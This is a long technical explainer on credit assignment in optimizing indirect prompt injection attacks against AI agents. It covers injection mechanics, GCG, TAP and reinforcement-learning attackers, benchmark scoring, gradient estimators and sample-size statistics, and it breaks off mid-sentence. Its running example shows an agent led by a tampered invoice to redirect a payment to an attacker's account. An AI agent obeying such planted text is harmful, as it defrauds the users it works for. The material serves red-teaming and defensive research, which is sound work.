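# Credit assignment when a prompt injection's harm appears several agent steps later

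## How an injection reaches an agent and how attacks on agents are scored

An AI agent is a language model that reasons about a task, calls a tool such as an email client or a banking interface, reads what the tool returns, and repeats these steps until the task is done. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker writes instructions into text the agent may read, such as an email, a file or a web page, and the agent may then act on them as though its user had given them. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) introduced the attack as "indirect prompt injection" in *Not what you've signed up for*, and likened processing untrusted retrieved text to executing arbitrary code.

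An injection's harm may not appear immediately. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes injections that steer a browser agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or even hundreds of steps. Anyone who wants to improve such an attack by trial and error, or test a defense against it, has to work out which earlier choices caused the later result, a problem machine learning researchers call credit assignment. Below, "injection" means the planted text itself, and "target agent" means the agent under attack.

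### How planted text gets into the agent's context

A run begins with a system message, in which the developer describes the agent's role and lists the tools it may call. The user's request comes next. The model then writes some reasoning and a tool call with its arguments. Ordinary software outside the model executes the call and adds the result, the tool output, to the conversation. The model reads the whole conversation again, including the new output, and writes its next step. The full sequence of reasoning, actions and tool outputs is the run's trajectory. A rollout is a run that someone carries out to see which trajectory results.

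Agents are vulnerable to injection because a language model takes in a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Software therefore has to flatten the conversation into one string, with markers to show which parts came from the developer, the user or a tool. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) explain in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* that only these markers separate the user's request from a tool output. Nothing in the model's architecture keeps the two apart. Developers can train a model to give less weight to instructions in tool outputs, but this only makes the model less likely to follow them.

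The agent also cannot ignore every instruction it finds. If a checkout page tells the visitor to log in first, an agent that disregards this instruction will not finish the purchase. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, point out that most instructions in third-party content are helpful in this way, and that the same sentence may deserve trust in a site's own interface but not in a user review.

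Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, in which someone, usually the user, tries to get a model to produce content that its safety training forbids. A jailbreaking user controls the model's input directly. In an indirect prompt injection, the user is the victim, and the attacker controls only a piece of text that the agent may encounter. A jailbreak succeeds once the model gives the forbidden answer in any wording, whereas an injection usually has to produce a particular tool call with the right arguments. That call may be ordinary in itself, since the agent is meant to do things like send emails and move money. *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) applies this difference to automated attacks, arguing that making a model more compliant in general does not make it more likely to issue the right call.

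### An example: paying the month's invoices

Suppose a company asks its agent to pay the month's invoices, and an attacker has altered one of them. The run takes eight steps.

1. The agent lists the invoices that are due.
2. It opens them. The altered invoice contains the injection, which now sits in the agent's context.
3. It looks up the suppliers in the company's payment records.
4. It changes one supplier's bank details to an account that the attacker controls.
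5. It checks the invoiced sums against the orders.
6. It prepares the payments.
7. The payments leave, one of them for the attacker's account.
8. It tells the user that it has paid the invoices.

Step 4 is the first deviating action, meaning the earliest action that the agent would not have taken without the injection. The money is lost three steps later. The tool call at step 7 may be identical to the one in a run without the injection (pay this supplier this amount), because the account number comes from the record. The call is harmful because of the change at step 4, which was caused by text from step 2.

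### Three ways to search for an injection

People can write injections by hand, and many tests still use fixed templates. An attack optimizer is any procedure that improves an injection by trying variants and scoring them. Most published optimizers fall into three families, which differ in how they generate new text and how much access to the target they need.

GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) is a prominent example of token search guided by gradients. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) built it for jailbreaking in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, extending an earlier method called AutoPrompt. The attacker picks a target text t, an affirmative opening of the model's reply, and looks for an input x that minimizes the loss −log p(t | x), which is small when the model is likely to begin with t. The gradient of the loss with respect to each token of the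 attacker's text roughly predicts which replacements would lower the loss. GCG computes the exact loss for a sample of those replacements, keeps the best one and repeats. This requires the model's weights, so an attacker targeting a commercial model that runs behind an interface can only optimize on an open model and hope that the text also works on the target. Hofer and colleagues adapted GCG to agents by making t a sentence in which the agent announces the attacker's action. Their version therefore optimizes only the probability of that announcement, not what happens in the rest of the rollout.

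Another family of attacks uses a language model to write the prompts. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) describes Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), which was also designed for jailbreaking. An attacker model writes several variations of a prompt, and an evaluator model discards the unpromising ones. The evaluator then scores the target's replies to the rest, and the best attempts become the starting points for another round, which also uses the history of earlier attempts. TAP doesn't need the target's weights, but it does need to send inputs and read the outputs, which is still a lot of access to an agent. In the version by Hofer and colleagues, the attacker model gets a score, the agent's full text response and any tool calls it made, whereas an outsider who plants an altered invoice at a company gets none of these. In practice, "query access" tends to mean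 that the attacker has a copy of the agent to practice on.

The newest family of attacks trains the attacker model itself by reinforcement learning, so that it becomes more likely to write texts like those that earned a high reward. *PISmith* (2026), one such method, treats these attacks as a recent group separate from search by an auxiliary model. Chen and colleagues train a small language model to write the final part of an injection. They run the target agent on the result and give a reward based on whether the attacker's goal was achieved and, optionally, whether the user's own task still succeeded. In their formulation, each step is one token of the injection. The agent's entire run, with all its reasoning and tool calls, happens inside a single evaluation after the last token, so the reward arrives only at the end.

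Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker can query the agent and detect whether the injected action took place. They concede that knowing whether the user's task succeeded is a stronger assumption, realistic mainly when the tester runs the environment. In OpenAI's internal testing, the attacker model has much more access. It can send a draft injection to a simulator and get back the target agent's full reasoning and actions, which outsiders do not see. OpenAI says this gives its own attacker an advantage over external ones. The company's post about this testing is also the source of the claim about tens or hundreds of steps, which it supports with one demonstration and no success rates.

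### Three test environments

Researchers compare attacks and defenses in simulated environments, three of which recur throughout the literature. *RAISED* (2026) presents a method for training models to resist injections and reports results on all three. The table's step and tool counts come from Li and colleagues.

| Environment | Test cases | Average steps per user task | Average number of tools | What the check covers |
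| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InjecAgent | 1,054 | 1 | 2 | The next action, or the next two |
| AgentDojo | 629 at first, later 949 | 3.49 | 19.87 | The environment after the run |
| AgentDyn | 560 | 7.10 | 33.33 | The outcome of the whole run |

*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) tests what an agent does after it receives a tool output containing an injection. It assumes that the agent has already made the right tool call. Each of 17 user requests is paired with each of 62 attacker instructions. Thirty of the instructions aim at direct harm, such as an unauthorized transfer, and these attacks count as successful if the agent's next action is the harmful call. The other 32 aim to steal data, which takes two actions, one to fetch the data and one to send it off. For these, GPT-4 simulates the output of the fetching tool, and the check extends to the following step.

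*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead runs the agent in four small simulated environments: an office workspace, a Slack team, a travel agency and a bank. Tool calls read and change stored data, so an email the agent sends ends up in the simulated mailbox. Each user task has a function that tests whether the agent did the job. Each injection task has a security function that can compare the environment before and after the run to test whether the attacker succeeded. One banking task, similar to the invoice example but shorter, is to read a bill from a file and pay it. AgentDojo places injections where the user's task will lead the agent to read them, so its scores don't account for the chance that the agent never encounters the injection.

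Li and colleagues built AgentDyn after finding that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan based on what it reads. AgentDyn has 60 user tasks in shopping, GitHub and daily-life settings. All of them require this kind of replanning and contain helpful third-party instructions that the agent has to follow. Injections appear only where an outsider could plausibly put them, such as in an advertising banner rather than the body of a web page.

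AgentDyn comes closest to the invoice example, with user tasks that average seven steps. That average does not measure how long after the agent reads the injection the harm occurs, and the attackers' instructions in AgentDyn are deliberately simple. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that their attacks are relatively weak against the latest models. By default they use a template from AgentDojo, which they suspect was already in newer models' training data. A low score on AgentDyn is therefore weak evidence that an agent would withstand an injection optimized against that agent.

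### Checking one response, or the state after the run

The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that met the attacker's goal according to the study's chosen check. The score therefore depends heavily on that check. In the invoice example, the agent reads the injection at step 2, and its next action is to look up the suppliers. An InjecAgent-style check would record this as a failed attack, even though the money is gone by step 7.

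A check on one response can also err in the opposite direction, by counting an attack as successful when the agent announces an action but then fails to carry it out. Hofer and colleagues guide their tree search with an evaluator model that scores an injection by the agent's first response. On the open model Qwen3-4B, AgentDojo's security functions confirmed only 52.3 percent of the attacks that the evaluator had scored as successful.

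Inspecting the environment after the run avoids both errors. Debenedetti and colleagues also stress that an injection good enough to hijack the agent might also hijack a language model acting as judge, whereas fixed code does not follow injected instructions. However, every score requires a full rollout. In the AgentDojo tests of *SecPO* (2026), another defensive training method, each candidate injection gets a fresh environment, and each query is one complete run of the agent.

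Even studies that use the same check may not report comparable rates. Zhan and colleagues report their main results over valid outputs only, excluding runs with malformed output. InjecAgent and AgentDojo give every test case equal weight, as *RAISED* notes, while AgentDyn averages the scores of its three settings. Repeated attempts make a larger difference. Hofer and colleagues found that one variant of tree search had an attack success rate of 4.7 percent against GPT-5, but 30 percent when they counted a pair of tasks as broken if any of four attempts succeeded. The rates also depend on the set-up. Li and colleagues told their agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, because the agents otherwise kept stopping, so their rates describe unsupervised agents. A request for confirmation before step 7 might have prevented the company's loss if someone had checked the account number.

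A state check also records very little about the run. AgentDojo has one injection task that requires the agent to book an expensive hotel and to email out the user's personal data. Debenedetti and colleagues found that GPT-4o often did one of the two but scored zero on the task. In the invoice example, the agent might change the bank details at step 4 and stop at step 6. A security function that tests whether money reached the attacker's account would score that run the same as one in which the agent ignored the injection, even though the altered details would still be on file when next month's invoices arrive.

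## What is being optimized, and what credit assignment means here

An attacker who wants the company's money does not care how the agent goes about paying the invoices. The attacker cares how likely the run is to end with money in the wrong account. Let x be the injection, τ the trajectory of one run, and R(τ) its outcome, which is 1 if the intended harm occurred and 0 if it did not. The trajectory objective is

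J(x) = E[R(τ)],

where E stands for the average over all the runs that could follow once x is in place, each weighted by its probability. Since R is always 0 or 1, J(x) is simply the probability of harm. If a tester runs the agent 100 times on the altered invoice and the money goes missing in 8 of those runs, the estimate of J(x) is 0.08. A published attack success rate usually pools results over many user tasks and many injections, so it can hide large differences in J between one injection and another.

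An attack optimizer that works directly on this objective looks for the x with the highest J(x). Each rollout gives it a long record of reasoning, tool calls and tool outputs, but only a single yes or no about whether x worked.

### Which parts of a run depend on the injection

Let aₜ be the agent's decision at step t (its reasoning and its tool call), oₜ the tool output that comes back, and hₜ everything in the agent's context just before it decides. The probability of a whole trajectory is then a product with two factors per step:

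P(τ | x) = p(a₁ | h₁) · P(o₁ | h₁, a₁) · p(a₂ | h₂) · P(o₂ | h₂, a₂) · …

The factors written with a small p come from the language model, and the others come from the tools. In the invoice example, the injection arrives with o₂, when the agent opens the invoices, so what the attacker wrote does not affect the probabilities of the agent's decisions at steps 1 and 2. From step 3 on, x is part of the context and can shift every decision.

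To improve x, an optimizer needs to know how J changes when x changes. Text does not change smoothly, but it helps to pretend at first that it does, so that J has a gradient, written ∇J, which is the direction of change in x that raises J fastest. Writing the average out as a sum over all possible trajectories gives

∇J(x) = Σ R(τ) ∇P(τ | x).

R stays outside the gradient because it depends only on what happened in the run. Nobody can list all the trajectories in this sum, but a standard identity, ∇P = P · ∇log P, turns it back into an average over runs that a tester can sample:

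∇J(x) = E[R(τ) ∇log P(τ | x)].

The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so ∇log P(τ | x) splits into one term per factor, and any factor that does not depend on x disappears. For the invoice run, this leaves

∇J(x) = E[R(τ) · (∇log p(a₃ | h₃) + ∇log p(a₄ | h₄) + … + ∇log p(a₈ | h₈))].

This is the score-function gradient, also known as REINFORCE after Ronald Williams's 1992 algorithm. Each term in the inner bracket is a score, which points in the direction that would make the agent's decision at that step more likely. To estimate the gradient, a tester with access to the model's weights runs the agent many times, adds up the scores in each run that ended in harm, and averages over all the runs.

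Steps 1 and 2 have no score, but they still affect the estimate. If the agent opens only some of the invoices and never sees the altered one, R is 0 however good the injection is. Chance variation before the agent reads the injection therefore only adds noise to the estimate.

The tools' factors normally drop out as well. The injection can influence which supplier the agent looks up, but once the agent has made that call, the payment system returns the same record whatever the invoice contained. The attacker therefore doesn't need to differentiate through the payment system's software, which would be nearly impossible.

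An exception arises when a tool stores the injected text and returns it later. Suppose the accounting software copies each invoice's comment field into the supplier's record. The lookup at step 3 then brings the injection into the context a second time, and that tool output depends directly on x. If the copy is verbatim, an optimizer can treat it as another place where x appears and take the gradient through both places. If the optimizer instead varies the invoice text while holding the lookup's output fixed, it evaluates a situation that cannot occur, with a new injection in the invoice and the old one in the supplier's record.

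A search tool that ranks documents by their wording is harder to handle because the injection changes which documents the tool is likely to return. The gradient must then include a term for the tool's probabilities, and the attacker usually cannot compute that term. No extra term is needed when the agent copies the injection into a note and reads the note later, because the formula already covers the agent's decision to copy it.

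### Why the gradient does not require credit for each step

In the formula, the same R multiplies every score. When a run ends with money stolen, the agent's closing message at step 8 gets as much weight as the change of bank details at step 4, even though the money was already gone by step 8.

Minsky discussed this difficulty in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961) for programs that play games such as checkers, where a great many decisions lead to a single win or loss. Sutton's dissertation, *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (1984), addressed the version in which the decisions are spread out over time.

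The equal weights look like a mistake, but the gradient estimate is still correct on average. For any given history hₜ, the probabilities of all the decisions the agent could make next add up to 1. They still add up to 1 after a change in x, so whatever one decision gains in probability, the others lose, and the average score at that history is zero:

E[∇log p(aₜ | hₜ) | hₜ] = 0.

By step 8, R no longer depends on what the agent writes, so the step contributes a constant times the gradient of the closing message's log-probability, which averages to zero. In a single run the message gets credit for a result it did not affect, but these errors cancel out over many runs. The score-function gradient is therefore unbiased, even if no one has worked out which step mattered.

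The equal weights give the estimate high variance, meaning that it changes a lot from one batch of rollouts to the next. A tester can reduce the variance by subtracting a baseline from R, which is any number that depends on the history but not on the decision at hand. This leaves the estimate's average unchanged, since the baseline also multiplies something that averages to zero. A natural choice is V(hₜ), the probability of harm given the history so far. The tester can also replace R with Q(hₜ, aₜ), the probability of harm once the agent has made its decision. The difference Q − V is the advantage of the decision, or how much it raised or lowered the chance of harm.

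Some invented numbers for the invoice example show the effect. Suppose an agent that has read the injection changes the bank details at step 4 with probability 0.1. If it has changed them, it prepares the payments at step 6 with probability 0.8 and otherwise stops. Suppose also that no other decision affects the probability of harm. That probability is then 0.08 before step 4 and 0.8 after the change.

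| Agent's decision | Weight R, money lost | Advantage, money lost | Weight R, agent stops at step 6 | Advantage, agent stops at step 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Step 3: look up suppliers | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Step 4: change bank details | 1 | +0.72 | 0 | +0.72 |
| Step 5: check the sums | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Step 6: prepare payments, or stop | 1 | +0.20 | 0 | −0.80 |
| Step 7: send payments | 1 | 0 | run over | run over |
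| Step 8: report to the user | 1 | 0 | run over | run over |

Both ways of weighting give the same gradient on average, but they differ in individual runs, most clearly when the agent changes the details and then stops. With R as the weight, that run contributes nothing to the gradient, while the advantages give different weights to the decision that served the attacker and the one that ended the attack.

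The values 0.08 and 0.8 have to be estimated, which also takes rollouts. An error in the baseline V doesn't change the average update to x, but an error in Q can push x in a direction that doesn't raise J. Dividing up credit is a way to learn from fewer runs, but a bad estimate of Q can make it worse than not dividing credit at all.

The advantages in each run of the table add up to its outcome minus 0.08, the probability of harm at the start, so they redistribute the final result over the steps. A method called RUDDER does something similar. It trains a network to predict the final reward from the run so far and credits each step with the change in that prediction. Sutton's earlier *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (1988) proposed learning from the difference between successive predictions, whereas conventional methods compared each prediction with the actual outcome.

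Hindsight credit assignment compares how likely a decision was beforehand with how likely it is among runs that had a given outcome. In the example, the change of bank details has probability 0.1 beforehand and 1 among runs that ended in loss, so it gets a lot of credit. Looking up the suppliers is equally likely in both cases, so it gets none.

Han, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Credit Policy Optimization*, use a related kind of hindsight to train agents with no attacker involved. They compare each step's result with those of steps in other rollouts where the agent saw the same thing, giving more weight to rollouts with a similar history. They then add credit for short-term progress. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, their success rates were 12.3 to 21.6 percentage points higher than those of GRPO, a common training method that applies one score to all the actions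 in a rollout. Their credit evidently helped even though it is not a pure advantage, since they note that it also rewards a step for being close to the end of a successful run.

The same technique should help an attacker less. Han and colleagues train the agent, so once they know that a decision was good, they can directly make it more likely. The attacker cannot change the agent's weights, so even knowing for certain that the attack succeeded because of step 4 only gives the attacker a less noisy estimate of how to change x.

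### Three questions that share a name

Work on attacks uses "credit assignment" for at least three different problems:

- Which of the agent's decisions carried the effect of the injection through to the harm?
- Which part of the injected text made the difference?
- Which of the attacker's own moves made the difference?

∇J has a component for each position in the injected text, and each component is a sum over the agent's decisions. A tester can compare components to see which words matter, and compare the terms within the sums to see which decisions matter. A tester who knows that the outcome depended on the decision at step 4 may still not know which sentence in the invoice caused that decision.

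The formula doesn't list the attacker's moves separately, because an attacker who plants one text makes only one move. Planting several texts also counts as one move if the attacker chooses them all before the run. The attacker makes more than one move only if they can see how the agent reacts and respond, for instance by answering an email the agent has sent.

The token-by-token steps in the method of Chen and colleagues are parts of the text and not moves in this sense, since all of them are in place before the target agent starts. Training a model to write the injection does change what the gradient contains, however. Let ρ(x) be the probability that the attacker model writes the injection x. The gradient with respect to the attacker model's weights is

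E[R(τ) ∇log ρ(x)].

None of the target agent's decisions appear here, so training the attacker model requires neither the agent's weights nor differentiating through the agent's run. The long chain of decisions between reading the injection and doing the harm affects the estimate only through R. This kind of attacker can therefore be trained without working out which agent decision mattered, and the delay's only effect is to make R noisier.

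### Credit by turn in multi-turn jailbreaks

In a multi-turn jailbreak, the attacker writes a new message after each of the target model's replies, so it makes sense to ask which of the attacker's messages mattered. Researchers have measured this.

He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Turns Matter*, train a small attacker model for conversations of up to five turns. To find out whether an earlier turn mattered, they delete that turn's attacker message and target reply from the finished conversation, then have the target answer the attacker's final message again. If a harmful final answer becomes harmless, they count the deleted turn as critical. In successful attacks, 47.1 percent of the turns they tested were critical and 52.9 percent were redundant. In failed attacks, deleting a turn made no difference in 94.1 percent of cases and made the attack succeed in the other 5.9 percent.

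These percentages are rough. The target's answers are partly random, so a second answer might be harmless even with nothing deleted, and some turns may be labeled "critical" only by chance. Deleting one turn at a time also misses substitutes, because if either of two messages would have been enough, both will look redundant.

He and colleagues then use the test in training. In successful conversations, they give more weight to turns whose deletion made the final answer less harmful, while keeping the average weight over the conversation at 1. In failed conversations, they instead put more of the blame on turns that drift off topic, or that are more or less harmful than is typical at that stage of a successful attack.

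With equal credit for every turn, the average success rate over three target models and three benchmarks was 72.37 percent. Weighting credit by turn in the successful conversations raised it to 77.45 percent, and doing the same in the failed ones raised it to 81.58 percent. The weights depend on the attacker's messages, so they are not a baseline, and the method no longer follows the exact gradient of the success probability. The gains suggest that this bias was worth accepting, at least in conversations this short.

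Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2025), in *There are Levels to It*, assign credit on two levels. One model picks a strategy for each turn and is trained to account for the harm that later turns may bring. Another model writes the message token by token. They contrast this with earlier attackers that treat each message as a separate choice with an immediate reward. To assign credit to a token, they start with the message's score and subtract its score with that token blanked out. This starting formula keeps the target's reply fixed, so the difference measures how the token affects the scoring model's output, not whether the target would have replied differently without it.

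Neither method carries over easily to an injection. An attacker who learns that the third message in a chat was wasted can write a better one, but can't change step 5 of the invoice run after learning that it was irrelevant. Deletion is also much simpler in a chat, because the remaining exchanges still form a conversation and the target only has to produce one new answer. Deleting step 4 from the invoice run would mean restoring the old bank details and rerunning every later step. He et al. leave agents to future work.

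### Expected harm and the likelihood of harmful outputs

An attacker can optimize the average outcome, as in J, or make a particular harmful output more likely, as GCG does with its fixed opening. The second approach is easier to compute, but the attack can still fail even when the chosen text becomes likely. In *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) describe a jailbreak of this kind in which the model Gemma 1.1 7B began with the target opening more than 60 percent of the time and then completed its answer harmlessly.

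Geisler and colleagues propose maximizing the expected reward over the model's possible replies instead, where the reward is a judge model's score of how harmful each reply is. If that score is a well-calibrated probability, the expected reward equals the probability of a harmful reply. J has the same form, with a whole run in place of a single reply. In their setup, as above, the model's weights stay fixed, and the attacker influences its behavior only by choosing the text it starts from.

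The attack uses the score-function gradient with a baseline. It samples several replies and weights each one by its reward minus the average reward of the others. This makes replies that are more harmful than average more likely, and the rest less likely. All the tokens in a reply share its weight. The fixed-opening attack is a special case in which the sampler always returns the chosen opening and the reward is always 1.

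Changing the objective while keeping GCG's search procedure raised the attack success rate on Llama 3 8B from 35 to 73 percent. This is good evidence that the choice of objective matters, but it is not a clean test of expected reward, for two reasons. First, almost every reply sampled early in an attack is harmless, so Geisler and colleagues mix in replies they know to be useful, such as the fixed opening, which biases the gradient estimate. Second, they measure success on the model's greedy reply, produced by always picking the most likely next token. They acknowledge that a harmful greedy reply does not imply that randomly sampled replies are harmful too, so the 73 percent is not an estimate of the expected reward they set out to maximize.

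Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Expected Harmfulness to Likelihood*, prove that the two approaches are closely connected. Let ψ(y) be the harmfulness of an output y, which cannot be negative, and p(y | x) the probability that the model produces y. Define a new distribution q that weights each output by its harmfulness:

q(y) = p(y | x) ψ(y) / E[ψ(y)].

Their identity is

∇log E[ψ(y)] = E_q[∇log p(y | x)],

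where E_q is the average over outputs drawn from q. The proof takes the score-function gradient and divides both sides by the expected harmfulness. Taking the logarithm changes the length of the gradient but not its direction. The direction that raises expected harm fastest is therefore also the direction that makes outputs drawn from q more likely.

The identity is easiest to interpret when harm is all or nothing. If y is a whole run and ψ is R, then q is the distribution of runs that end in harm. In the invoice example, the attacker raises the chance of loss by making the agent's decisions in those runs more likely, weighting each run by how often it occurs among them. A fixed target sentence is a good choice only to the extent that making it more likely pushes x in the same direction as making those runs more likely.

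Xu and colleagues assume that expected harm is above zero, that the gradient can pass inside the average, that ψ doesn't depend directly on the injected text, and that the set of possible outputs is the same whatever that text is. The last assumption fails for whole runs if a tool returns the injection verbatim, because a run containing one version of the text can't occur with another. The identity holds only at the current x. Changing x changes the distribution of successful runs, so an attacker who keeps raising the likelihood of an old sample is no longer maximizing expected harm.

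Xu and colleagues argue that using q avoids the early phase in which almost every sample is harmless, but they concede that sampling from it directly is difficult when harm is rare. The obvious method is to run the agent until an attack succeeds, which takes an average of 100 rollouts per sample if J(x) is 0.01. Xu and colleagues instead edit recorded rollouts to contain the attacker's target action. The identity therefore motivates the attack they test but doesn't guarantee that the attack follows the gradient of expected harm.

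### Why gradients only suggest candidates

All these derivations treat x as continuous, but an injection is a sequence of discrete tokens. To get a gradient, gradient-based attacks represent each token as a vector with a 1 at its position in the vocabulary and 0s everywhere else, then compute the gradient as though the entries could be fractions. The gradient therefore describes small steps toward mixtures of tokens, which can't be written in an invoice. Replacing one token with another is a much larger change, and its effect can differ greatly from what the gradient predicts.

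This is why GCG still has to score the replacements that the gradient proposes. In tests on Llama 3 8B, Geisler and colleagues found that a good way to choose among replacements mattered more than a good gradient for proposing them. Their attack still beat ordinary GCG by a wide margin when it proposed replacements at random and used their new objective to choose among them. It also worked well when it proposed replacements with the old fixed-opening gradient and chose with the new objective.

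Choosing among candidates is harder when the harm comes at the end of a long run, because J can't be computed exactly for each candidate the way GCG's loss can. Geisler and colleagues score candidates by how they change the probability of replies that the model has already produced. A tester could do the same with recorded agent runs, by computing how likely the agent's past decisions would be with the new injection in the invoice. This requires no new tool calls, but finding routes to the harm that no recorded run has taken requires fresh rollouts with the new text.

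## Random tool outputs and random model choices

If a tester runs the agent twice on the same altered invoice, the money may go missing in one run and reach the supplier in the other. A single run is therefore a poor estimate of J(x), and an attack optimizer that relies on one will often keep the wrong injection.

### Where the randomness comes from

Some of the randomness comes from the model. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors likely tokens. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, but runs still aren't repeatable because servers batch requests and round numbers slightly differently each time. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on GitHub issues, with no attacker involved.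 Over ten passes through the same 500 issues, one agent at temperature 0 resolved between 19.8 and 25.2 percent of them.

Temperature 0 can also change the success rate. Another of their agents resolved 31.4 percent of the issues at temperature 1 but 20.4 percent at temperature 0. An injection's success rate at temperature 0 may therefore differ from its rate in normal use. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) accepts deterministic output as a control but measures attack success on repeated samples at an ordinary temperature.

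Tools also add randomness. *Firefly* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) built training tasks for agents from 993 real tools and found that many gave different outputs for the same input. The outputs of weather and stock tools change over time, and a fortune-telling tool returns a random result on every call. Live services may also be unavailable or reject repeated calls.

The environment's starting state also affects the outcome. If one rollout changes the supplier's bank details and the tester doesn't change them back, the money in the next rollout goes to the attacker even if the agent ignores the injection. To avoid this, *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026) starts every run in a fresh container, an isolated copy of the system with nothing left over from earlier runs. In a real company, the attacker doesn't control the starting state and may not know it.

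The attacker may not know the user's task either. Hofer and colleagues compared injections optimized for one known task with "task-universal" injections, optimized over a set of 18 task pairs (a user's task combined with an attacker's goal). Against GPT-5, the universal injections succeeded on 30 percent of the task pairs in at least one of four attempts, while single-task injections succeeded on only about 14 percent, despite having almost the same average success rate. However, the universal injections failed completely against GPT-5 in the travel setting, which the optimization had not included. For an attacker who doesn't know the task, J(x) has to include an average over the tasks that users might give, and an injection with a good average may still never work on some of them.

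### How an early difference changes the rest of a run

Bjarnason and colleagues compared runs of the same task token by token. For one agent, the median first difference was at the fifth token at temperature 1 and the 56th at temperature 0. After the first difference, the two runs have different contexts, so all later probabilities can differ too.

In one pair of runs at temperature 0, the model wrote the same 93 tokens of reasoning, then described its plan to search the code in slightly different words. One run then searched a single file and the other a whole directory. The first run put its fix in the wrong place and failed, while the second succeeded. Two runs can't prove that the wording caused the different outcomes, since later random choices also differed, but they show how quickly runs of the same agent can diverge.

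The same thing can happen in the invoice example. In one rollout, the agent looks up all the suppliers at once at step 3, gets a long table, and changes the bank details at step 4. In another, it happens to look up the suppliers one at a time. The full record for the supplier on the altered invoice includes a note that the accounts department must confirm new bank details by phone, so the agent stops and asks. The injection is the same in both rollouts, but the agent has read different things by the time it decides whether to follow the injection.

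If an optimizer tried one injection in the first rollout and a slightly different one in the second, it would rate the first injection higher, even though the difference in outcome came from how the agent happened to look up the suppliers.

### Telling two injections apart

Suppose one injection causes the harm in 6 percent of rollouts and another in 10 percent. If a tester runs each of them n times, the difference between the two observed rates has a standard error of

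√[(0.06 · 0.94 + 0.10 · 0.90) / n] = √(0.1464 / n).

The usual convention is a two-sided test at the 5 percent level with 80 percent power. This means that the tester would wrongly report a difference between two equally good injections 5 percent of the time, and would detect the real difference 80 percent of the time. To meet both conditions, the true difference of 0.04 has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors, which gives

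n = 2.80² · 0.1464 / 0.04² ≈ 720.

The comparison therefore takes about 720 rollouts of each injection, or 1,440 in total. Detecting a smaller difference, such as 6 percent versus 8 percent, would take about 2,550 rollouts of each.

Bjarnason and colleagues did a similar calculation for coding agents, using the typical variation between runs. They found that detecting an improvement of two percentage points takes about 9 runs per agent, and detecting an improvement of one point takes about 36. Each run covers all 500 tasks, so this is about 4,500 and 18,000 rollouts per agent, respectively.

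An optimizer needs less certainty than a published comparison does, because it can correct a bad choice in a later round. But with few rollouts, bad choices are common. If the tester runs each of the two injections 20 times, the worse one scores higher about 22 percent of the time, and they tie about as often.

### Picking a winner by luck

The problem gets worse when an optimizer compares many candidates and keeps the best. Suppose it has 100 candidate injections that all have a true success rate of 6 percent, and it tries each one 10 times. There is an 85 percent chance that at least one will succeed three or more times. If one does, the optimizer will pick an injection that seems to work at least 30 percent of the time but is no better than the rest.

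The optimizer can also miss a much better candidate. If one of the 100 has a true rate of 20 percent and the others stay at 6 percent, the optimizer picks the better one only about one time in five, assuming it breaks ties at random. Generating more candidates doesn't solve this, because it also gives weak ones more chances to score well by luck. Proposal quality may not be the main bottleneck, since Hofer and colleagues found that random token proposals did about as well as gradient-guided ones.

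A tester can at least avoid reporting the inflated rate by rerunning the chosen injection and counting only the new rollouts. Hofer and colleagues evaluate each finished injection six times. Six rollouts give little information about a single injection, since one that succeeds 10 percent of the time will fail all six times in 53 percent of cases. But Hofer and colleagues average over 80 task pairs and four optimization runs per pair, so each single-task attack gets 1,920 evaluation rollouts per target model.

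The optimization needs repeated runs because the search is random and may find a good injection in one attempt but not in the next. *Divide and Inject* (2026) measures this variation by running two search methods three times each on the same 81 combinations of task and attacker's goal. Across four target models, the standard deviation of the success rate was 0.7 to 3.8 percentage points for one method and 1.9 to 5.8 for the other. A difference of only a few points between two methods after one search each may therefore come from randomness in the search.

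### Averaging over rollouts and tasks

The simplest remedy is to run each injection more often and average the results. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of rollouts, so halving it takes four times as many rollouts. *I Think, Therefore I Attack* uses 50 runs for each of 24 combinations of task, model and injection style, or 1,200 runs in total. A reviewer read every transcript to decide whether the attack had succeeded. Even with 50 runs, an observed success rate of 10 percent is compatible with a true rate from about 4 to 21 percent.

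It also matters how the tester spreads the rollouts over tasks. With m rollouts on each of k randomly chosen tasks, the variance of the estimated success rate is

B / k + W / (k · m),

where B is the variance of the success rate between tasks, and W is the average variance between rollouts of the same task. Increasing m reduces only the second term. Suppose an injection works half the time on a fifth of all tasks and never on the others, so that J(x) is 0.10, B is 0.04 and W is 0.05. With 10 rollouts on each of 10 tasks, the standard error is 6.7 percentage points. With one rollout on each of 100 tasks, it is only 3 points, although the number of rollouts is the same.

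An attacker who knows the user's task can ignore B. For everyone else, running one task repeatedly gives a precise result for that task but may provide little information about other tasks.

### Reusing the same random draws

Another remedy is to compare candidates using the same random noise. A sampler can pick each token by adding random noise to the log-probability of every possible token and choosing the one with the highest total. Two runs with the same noise pick the same token whenever their probabilities are the same, and often when the probabilities are only similar.

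Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, use this to compare different language models. If R₁ and R₂ are the two scores, then

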